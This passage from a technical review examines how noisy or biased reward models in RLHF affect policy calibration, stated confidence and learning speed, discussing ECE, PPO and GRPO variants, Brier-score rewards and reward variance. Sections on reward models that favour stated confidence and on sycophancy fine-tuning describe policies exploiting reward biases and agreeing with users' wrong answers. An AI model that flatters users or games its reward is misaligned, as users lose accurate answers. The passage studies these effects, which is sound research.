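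| Reward | Gap in A's favour | Favoured answer | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.20 | A | 93% | 60% | 33 points |
| Noisy | 1.05 | A | 81% | 60% | 21 points |
| Noisy, rescaled | 2.20 | A | 93% | 60% | 33 points |
| Noisy, ranking reversed | −1.05 | B | 66% | 40% | 26 points |
| Noisy, ranking reversed, rescaled | −2.20 | B | 86% | 40% | 46 points |

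If noise reverses the ranking on one question in five, the policy's ECE is 0.22 without rescaling and 0.36 with it, compared with 0.33 for the clean reward. The favoured answer is right 56% of the time in both noisy cases. A policy trained on noisy labels could therefore be less accurate than one trained on clean labels and still look better calibrated.

No published experiment appears to have trained policies on randomly flipped preference labels and compared their calibration. A direct test would need a clean run, a noisy run and a noisy run with rescaled scores. Under the same training recipe, the noisy run without rescaling should have the lowest ECE, but most of its advantage should disappear when the runs are compared at equal KL divergence. In the example, the clean reward moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.29 and the shrunken reward moves it by 0.10, but two policies that had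 moved equally far towards A would be equally confident. Any difference that remained at equal KL would suggest that noise had changed how the reward model ranks responses as well as the size of the gaps between their scores.

### Measuring confidence in token probabilities

Comparisons of training methods support the idea of sharpening, although they do not vary the quality of the reward. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured confidence from token probabilities on seven tasks. For classification, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

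Qwen3-4B had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.163. Its confidence was close to zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one above a certain level of accuracy. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

They attribute this to the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning fits the frequencies in its data, so an answer that is right in 70% of similar examples should end up with a probability near 70%. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any token with a positive advantage, even a slight one. This argument fits training without a KL penalty better, because with a penalty the optimum stops short of certainty. The supervised model was also trained directly on what was being measured, since the training data covered all seven tasks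 and the questions about whether an answer was correct.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper also reports that the probability of the final answer token varied little across the base model's sampled responses, so reinforcement learning had few well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

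After a policy has written several sentences arguing for B, the token for B is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the argument. The token's probability can therefore overstate the policy's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also reports that answer-token probabilities were inflated because the model had usually committed to an answer during its reasoning. An experimenter can avoid this by sampling, say, 50 complete responses to a question and counting the share that end in each answer. That share estimates the policy's overall probability of giving the answer, which is the probability that sharpening changes.

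### Reward models that prefer stated confidence

A policy's stated confidence can change for a different reason, because the reward model scores the statement along with the answer. Leng and colleagues tested this in October 2024 with RewardBench's pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They ran four tests:

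- The original pairs, without confidence scores, measured ordinary ranking ability.
- In the reversed test, the chosen response carried low confidence and the rejected one high confidence.
- Another test compared each chosen response with an identical copy, one with high confidence and the other with low.
- The last test did the same with each rejected response.

The main models were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose token probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. Both ranked the original pairs well but preferred the rejected response much more often in the reversed test. When the two texts were identical, both consistently favoured the copy with high confidence, whether the copied response was the chosen or the rejected one.

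The copies that differ only in their confidence number give the clearest evidence, because nothing else can explain the reward model's preference. A preference for high confidence may be appropriate on chosen responses but is more clearly a fault on rejected ones. A rejected response can still be correct, though, and just less helpful than the chosen one.

Every other reward model Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to some degree. The bias was weaker when they removed the instruction to state confidence and left only the attached score. They point out that ordinary preference data rarely contains such scores, so the reward models were probably extrapolating from other signs of confidence. The tests don't show whether the models learned this from annotators.

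### From the reward model to the policy

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B policies on 20,480 prompts. Plain PPO used an ordinary reward model and prompts that didn't ask for confidence. A second version, PPO†, used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts included an instruction to state confidence. Two proposed fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, also included the instruction.

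PPO-M changes the reward model. For each preference pair, Leng and colleagues made copies of both responses with high and low confidence and fine-tuned the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The method needs no reference answers, but it depends on correct preference labels, because a flipped label would teach the model to favour high confidence on the worse response. For datasets with quality scores, Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose scores differed widely.

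PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the remaining text, and compares that score r̂ with a running average Δ of recent scores:

reward = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the main experiment. If the running average is 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence. A response that scores 0 gets −1 with full confidence and 1 with zero confidence.

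The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when Llama3-8B answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Test | Before PPO | Plain PPO | PPO† | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
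| Object Counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Average | 0.426 | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.334 |

Plain PPO mostly improved calibration for Llama3-8B in Leng and colleagues' results, although they write that it made calibration worse. Across tests with and without step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons under plain PPO and rose in nine of twelve under PPO†. Plain PPO gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the bias because the training prompts never asked for a confidence score.

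ECE can also fall while confidence rises. If a policy is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, average confidence would then be about 93% before training, 94% after plain PPO and almost 100% after PPO†. Plain PPO lowered ECE there because accuracy rose by nearly five points, more than confidence did.

On Object Counting, the PPO† policy had an accuracy of 50.3% and an ECE of 0.497. These add up to 1, as they would if the policy stated full confidence on every question. Its ECE was slightly lower than before training only because its accuracy had risen from 48.3%. Experimenters should therefore report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE.

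### What the ablation establishes

PPO† is the important comparison for PPO-M because both started from the same policy and used the same prompts, algorithm and training settings, but their reward models treated stated confidence differently. PPO-M had the lower ECE in all twelve direct-answer comparisons across Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is causal evidence that changing the reward model can change a policy's stated confidence.

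PPO-M's improvement in calibration is only weak evidence that the original bias caused the overconfidence, because PPO-M also trains the reward model to penalise high confidence on poor responses. Running PPO-C with w at 0 would be a neutral comparison, since the reward would not depend on the stated confidence. Leng and colleagues tried w at 0.5, 1 and 2, and the average ECE in direct answers was 0.410, 0.370 and 0.334. If that trend continued to 0, ECE would be about 0.45, only slightly below the 0.459 of PPO†. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the new incentive, which a run with w at 0 would test directly.

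The benefit of PPO-M also depended on the loss used. When Leng and colleagues combined it with the ordinary ranking loss, the average ECE was 0.453, almost the same as with the unmodified reward model. They give one figure per condition without error bars, so some differences may be due to chance. They also compare the policies after a fixed training recipe rather than at equal KL, so some differences may reflect how far each policy moved from its starting point.

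Neither fix made stated confidence much more informative. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In the direct-answer tests on Llama3-8B, AUROC averaged 0.55 before PPO, 0.51 after PPO†, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C. The fixes reduced ECE mainly by lowering confidence overall.

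The formula for PPO-C helps explain this. With w at 2, it simplifies to Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), where s is the stated confidence, r̂ is the response's score and Δ is the average score. The expected reward is therefore highest at maximum confidence when the expected score is above average, and at zero confidence when it is below. The formula gives the model no incentive to state 70% confidence when its chance of being right is 70%.

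All these results concern the numerical confidence that the policy states when asked. They don't show whether token probabilities changed or whether ordinary replies sounded more confident. Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ considerably. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that RLHF-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

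### Sycophancy and token probabilities

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether a reward with a systematic error also affects token probabilities. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. A rule gave the model 1 point for agreeing with the user, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything in between. It also gave a bonus of up to 0.5 points for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

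Sahoo then gave the policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions and used the probability of its chosen option as its confidence. ECE was 0.103, against 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a control fine-tuned on correct answers. Neither the rise of 0.006 over the original (p = 0.38) nor the rise of 0.005 over the control (p = 0.41) was statistically significant, although the paper's title uses the word "collapse". The abstract pairs the first difference with the second p-value.

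The test could have detected only a large effect. Each ECE has a 95% interval about 0.05 wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.019 for the difference between two models. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.04. The change would have to be about 0.05, half the original model's ECE, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.006, but the published intervals suggest that the same kind of test would need closer to 75,000. The intervals also imply a two-sided p-value of about 0.75 for that difference. The published p-values therefore look one-sided, although Sahoo describes the tests as two-sided. A test that paired the models' results on each question would need fewer questions, because the models tend to get the same ones wrong.

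More questions would not help if the policy never became sycophantic. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled replies. Because the training loss rose from 0.00007 to 0.016, Sahoo infers that the policy shifted, but a change in loss doesn't show that it learned to agree. A reply could also earn the full point by repeating the planted answer and correcting it, as long as it used no word on a fixed list, such as "wrong" or "incorrect". An experimenter should measure how often the trained policy endorses planted answers before interpreting its calibration.

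Neither control was trained using GRPO with a clean reward, so even a significant rise in ECE could have come from sharpening rather than the faulty reward. Using GRPO to train another policy, with the same prompts and number of steps but a reward for correct answers, would separate the two causes. The experimenter could also include some test questions in which a user suggests an answer, because a policy might become overconfident only when it can agree with a user.

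### Rewarding accurate confidence

Work since 2025 has tried to reward the right level of confidence directly. A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer:

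reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, so the policy gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence accurately. That reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the policy states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

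The point for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a policy could receive a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic score, though proper, can favour wrong answers because its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive −0.19 on average even with accurate confidence, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0.

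Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs were removed, so the evidence was often incomplete. An automatic checker compared the model's answers with an answer key. Six other datasets were used to test the model on unfamiliar questions.

| Policy | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
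|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward alone, accuracy and ECE add up to 1 on HotpotQA and almost exactly 1 on the unfamiliar tests, and AUROC is at chance, so the policy was evidently stating full confidence nearly every time. Its ECE improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the unfamiliar tests accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE. Testing only familiar questions would have suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning improved calibration.

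The Brier reward made confidence more informative, which PPO-M and PPO-C largely failed to do. It also reduced ECE on the unfamiliar tests to 0.21, which is still high. Some of the benefit came from prompting the policy to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more. Without that analysis, the policy trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the policy trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

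Later work found a similar pattern in other models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. The correctness reward left Qwen 2.5 3B overconfident, while a Brier reward and a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores calibrated it well. The trend was similar in most other combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on one mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted answers distorted the measurement.

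Scoring-rule rewards can teach the policy only if its responses state different levels of confidence. If all eight responses in a group state 100%, the Brier term gives no information about whether 70% would have been better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this lack of variety as an obstacle. It adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to state a wide range of confidence levels, with targets drawn from the model's own sampled responses. Calibration and discrimination improved across 16 benchmarks.

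The training algorithm can also make a model miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes, using the logarithmic score as the reward. In simulated data, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed, and ECE was 0.239. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy hardly differed. Models trained with PPO and RLOO were also well calibrated in both experiments.

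For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of occurring and a group of three responses predicts 70%, 80% and 90%. The standard deviation of their logarithmic scores is 0.10 if the event occurs and 0.45 if it does not, because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes severely. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the reward for a confident success over four times as much as the penalty for a confident failure. Without the division, the expected advantage is −0.02 for the 90% prediction and 0.02 for the correct 80% prediction. With it, these become 0.69 and 0.08.

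This is the closest available evidence that rescaling rewards can cause overconfidence. It concerns random outcomes rather than wrong preference labels, so it doesn't test the earlier prediction about label noise directly.

Scoring-rule rewards are also affected by errors in the checker that marks answers as right or wrong. A model maximises its expected reward by stating the probability that the checker will accept its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right. If a checker wrongly rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an answer that is right 90% of the time is accepted 73% of the time, so training favours underconfidence. If the checker accepts every right answer but also half the wrong ones, because they sound plausible, an answer that is right 60% of the time is accepted 80% of the time, so training favours overconfidence.

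Using a reward model instead of an answer key to judge correctness could introduce the same errors. The experimenter can find them by calculating ECE twice, once with the reward model's judgements and once with independently checked answers. A policy whose ECE is low on the first and high on the second has learned to predict the reward model's mistakes.

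## Measuring how the spread of rewards sets learning speed

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make the policy learn slowly. The ranking determines which responses should become more likely, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for the responses the policy writes.

Razin and colleagues measure this distance with reward variance. For one prompt x, it is

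reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average reward for x)²

where both averages run over the responses y that the policy produces. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a prompt, of which A is the best and D the worst. Both reward models below rank all four correctly:

| Response | Starting probability | Wide spacing | Narrow spacing |
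|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 33% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| C | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 33% | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| Reward variance | | 0.246 | 0.008 |

The narrow model clearly separates A from the rest, but the policy generates A only 1% of the time. The narrow model gives nearly equal scores to the other 99% of responses.

### Why a small spread flattens the objective

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training changes the number for response y at a rate of

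π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The rate for B is 0.195 with wide spacing and 0.0036 with narrow spacing, so the push towards B is over 50 times weaker. The push towards A is only 0.009 in both cases, because A's low probability cancels most of the benefit of its high score. With narrow spacing, moving probability between B, C and D barely changes the average score, so the objective is nearly flat.

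Razin and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a minimum training time. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, then

time to gain a fixed amount of reward ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to one eighth doubles the minimum time. If every training prompt were like the example, the narrow model's minimum time would be about three times the wide model's. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the reward model's score, because it restricts how fast the policy can change. The proof also shows that the slope can't steepen quickly once training begins.

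The theorem covers language models that write one token at a time, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Its constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the formula is better for comparing reward models than for predicting a number of steps. The formula also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

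### A perfect ranking can be slower than a poor one

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy, one that ranks every pair correctly and one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to reach a given gain in gold reward can be arbitrarily long with the accurate model but stays below a fixed limit with the inaccurate one.

The accurate model ranks all the responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives one good response the top score and all the others low scores, in reverse order of quality. With four responses, it ranks only the three pairs that include the good response correctly, out of six. With a thousand responses, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still learns quickly from the inaccurate model because the response it scores highest is a good one. The upper bound on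 learning time is inversely proportional to that response's starting probability, so the policy must already produce it sometimes.

This proof needs stronger assumptions than the first. It assumes a tabular policy, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable number and learning about one response doesn't affect any other. It also assumes very small steps and exact gradients, as if the algorithm scored every possible response instead of a sample. The guarantee of fast learning also requires a weak KL penalty.

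A more general version of the theorem shows that both fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. An inaccurate model's advantage may also be temporary, because its errors matter more as training continues. For best-of-n sampling, the spacing of rewards makes no difference, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

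### Testing the theory with a flattened gold reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the AlpacaFarm instruction data. They relabelled the UltraFeedback preference pairs with ArmoRM, which served as the gold reward. They used 80% of the data to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning.

They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose preference pairs came from the starting policy's own responses. They also made a flattened copy of the gold reward by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to every prompt.

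| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Every model's scores were rescaled to have a total variance of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the gold reward's variance lies between prompts. RLOO, the algorithm in this experiment, cannot use that part because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

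Training on the flattened copy raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gap was larger when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Over longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

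Comparing the gold reward with its flattened copy gives the clearest evidence about spacing, because the two have identical rankings. However, the flattened copy gives almost no signal on half the prompts and a normal signal on the other half, so the policy loses half its useful training data. It therefore doesn't represent a reward model whose scores are slightly narrow everywhere.

Across the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses both fall as the share of training pairs drawn from the policy falls, so either could explain slower learning.

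Razin and colleagues also report how well each measure predicted the increase in gold reward after one epoch, across the five trained models and the flattened copy:

| Experiment | Correlation with reward variance | With accuracy | With the average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
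| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

With only six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation for variance alone exceeds this threshold in the main experiment but in none of the repeats. The average of variance and accuracy does better, which fits the idea that a useful reward model needs both.

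### When an error speeds up learning

A gold reward may also be slower than an imperfect one for reasons other than low variance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses it already writes often.

For example, suppose the best response has a starting probability of 1% and a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The initial push towards the mediocre response is then about 26 times as strong as towards the best one, by the rate formula above. The average reward soon climbs to nearly 0.8. By then the policy produces little except the mediocre response, the reward variance is close to zero, and progress towards the best response almost stops.

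If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy learns more slowly at first but never gets stuck on that response. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start of training. Their proof also assumes exact gradients, small steps and, in its main form, responses that don't affect one another's probabilities.

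The faulty reward in this example has a starting variance of 0.04, compared with 0.70 for the gold reward. Starting variance is therefore a poor guide to how long a policy takes to reach the best responses. It is a better guide to how soon the first gains come, which is sooner with the gold reward here.

### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy wrote each of the four responses in the first example 25% of the time, the narrow model's variance would rise from 0.008 to 0.15, because response A would appear more often.

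Razin and colleagues use this effect in their third theorem. For tabular policies, they construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies with the same initial gold reward. Training with each reward model is quick for one group and arbitrarily slow for the other, because the model rewards a response that only one group produces often.

They then trained six starting policies with four public reward models, again using RLOO. The table gives the average increase in gold reward over three runs:

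| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
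| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, gave the largest gain for four policies. It was clearly not the best choice for Pythia-1B or the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the differences were within the variation between runs.

These results show that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they don't show that variance is the reason. On Pythia-1B's responses, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were equally accurate (70.0%), yet GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced the larger gain despite its lower variance (0.405 against 0.528). The public reward models also differ in size, base model and training data. In a related case, Malik and colleagues saw PPO performance drop when model lineages were mismatched.

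Newer reward models that write out a judgement still have this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better in static evaluation, but models that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

### How much rescaling can fix

Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change. They suggest that when the true differences between scores are small, sampling noise dominates the estimated gradient, and scaling enlarges the noise along with the differences. Their optimiser, Adam, is probably another reason, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels a constant factor, although scaling still changes the balance between the reward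 and the KL penalty.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect because it rescales each prompt separately. If a group contains one each of responses B, C and D from the first example, both reward models give B an advantage of 1.22 and D an advantage of −1.22, so the difference in spacing disappears. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, only the sign of the score difference remains.

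Razin and colleagues repeated part of the public reward-model experiment with GRPO and again found that the best reward model varied, although some differences were small. They apparently kept two responses per prompt. If so, the spacing of the scores could have had almost no direct effect, and the differences more likely came from how the reward models ranked responses. A better test would train one policy on the gold reward and another on its flattened copy, both with GRPO. If spacing caused the slow learning, most of the gap should disappear.

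Dividing by the standard deviation rescales real differences and errors alike. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 96% of the variance in rewards is real. On a prompt where they have a standard deviation of 0.02, only 4% is. Without the division, the second prompt would produce updates about a fifth as large as the first, but GRPO gives both prompts equal weight.

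*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses the same problem and reports that, with a Bradley-Terry style reward, removing the division improved both quality and diversity. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the division, the minimum squared error of the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to reward variance. Halving the variance therefore doubles this minimum, and sampling twice as many responses brings it back down.

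*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports keeping the division, explaining it as an automatic adjustment of step size for each prompt, which helps when small reward differences are real. In experiments in *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, omitting the division made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated, but either choice worked when rewards varied more.

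*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to raise reward variance within each group of responses. It moves scores towards the top and bottom of the allowed range while keeping their average the same and without reversing the order of any two. For four equally likely responses with scores of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, it gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. With each of two reward models, Pythia policies trained with groups of eight responses gained gold reward faster than with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four runs.

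The experiment doesn't show that greater variance caused the improvement, because GRPO then divides by the rewards' standard deviation. In the four-response example, the advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their variance is the same, but the middle responses now count for more and the extreme ones for less. The method also creates ties, which discards some of the ranking. Running both versions without the division would help separate the effect of variance from that of the change in the distribution's shape.

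### Fast learning in the wrong direction

High reward variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and the lowest accuracy on their responses. For every policy, training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but for four of them it produced the smallest rise in gold reward. When Pythia-2.8B was trained with RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model's score rose by 0.583 and gold reward by 0.094, compared with 0.288 and 0.167 when it was trained with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

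The formula for the optimal policy shows how speed and direction combine. When β is large enough for the policy to move only a little from its starting point, two approximations hold for each prompt:

gain in gold reward ≈ ρ × σ(reward) × σ(gold) / β

KL divergence ≈ σ(reward)² / (2β²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the policy's responses, so σ(reward)² is the reward variance, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. Suppose one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 with the gold scores, while another's have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.6. Both models produce the same early gain in gold reward at the same β, but the first moves the policy four times as far in KL divergence.

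Combining the two formulas removes the spread altogether:

gain in gold reward ≈ ρ × σ(gold) × √(2 × KL divergence)

At equal KL, only the correlation distinguishes the reward models. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Comparing policies only at equal KL would therefore hide slow learning caused by low variance, which is another reason to also report results after equal numbers of steps.

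### Measuring variance before a run

Developers can estimate reward variance without training the policy. Razin and colleagues' procedure needs only sampled responses and the reward models under comparison:

1. Draw about 500 prompts from those planned for reinforcement learning, and sample ten responses to each from the starting policy, with the same settings as in training.
2. Score all 5,000 responses with each reward model. Subtract each model's overall average and divide by its overall standard deviation.
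3. Calculate the variance of the ten scores for each prompt, then average over the prompts.

The average can hide prompts on which the reward model gives no useful signal, which was the case for half the prompts with the flattened gold reward. Developers should therefore also check how much the figures vary between prompts. Ten responses give only a rough figure for any one prompt, with a standard error of about 47% if the scores are normally distributed, so prompts with suspicious figures need more responses.

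Scoring the same responses with the gold reward gives the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores for each prompt. If gold scores are expensive, as with human judgement, a random subset of prompts is enough. A reward model with high variance and low correlation is likely to change the policy quickly without improving it much. Scoring the responses twice with the reward model won't reveal a low correlation, because the model usually makes the same errors both times.

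Shang and colleagues propose another check, which counts a ranking error only if the worse response scores above the policy's average, because errors below that average rarely make a response more likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with that gain stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Measurements on the starting policy can therefore rule out some poor reward models, but choosing among the rest still requires short training runs. Repeating the variance measurement at each checkpoint would show whether a run has slowed because the reward model now gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

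## Measuring what wrong rewards do to learning speed and final performance

Wrong rewards might only slow a policy's learning, or they might leave it worse however long training continues. To tell these apart, researchers need a reward known to be correct, which a learned reward model can't provide. The cleanest experiments therefore replace the reward model with a verifier, such as an accurate answer key or test suite. Researchers corrupt a chosen share of the verifier's rewards during training, then evaluate the policy with the uncorrupted version.

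The mathematics of these experiments also applies to preference training, because algorithms such as GRPO process a reward in the same way whatever its source, but the size of the damage may differ. A simulated verifier often makes a new random error each time it scores a response, so it may reject the response in one epoch and accept it in the next, and the errors partly cancel. A reward model repeats its error whenever the policy writes the same response. Random noise in preference labels also affects the policy only through the reward model, which may average the noise out or memorise it.

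### How J scales the learning signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what GRPO does with a noisy verifier. Suppose the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability p. The verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones. Right answers then earn 1 − m on average and wrong answers earn f. The difference between them is Youden's index:

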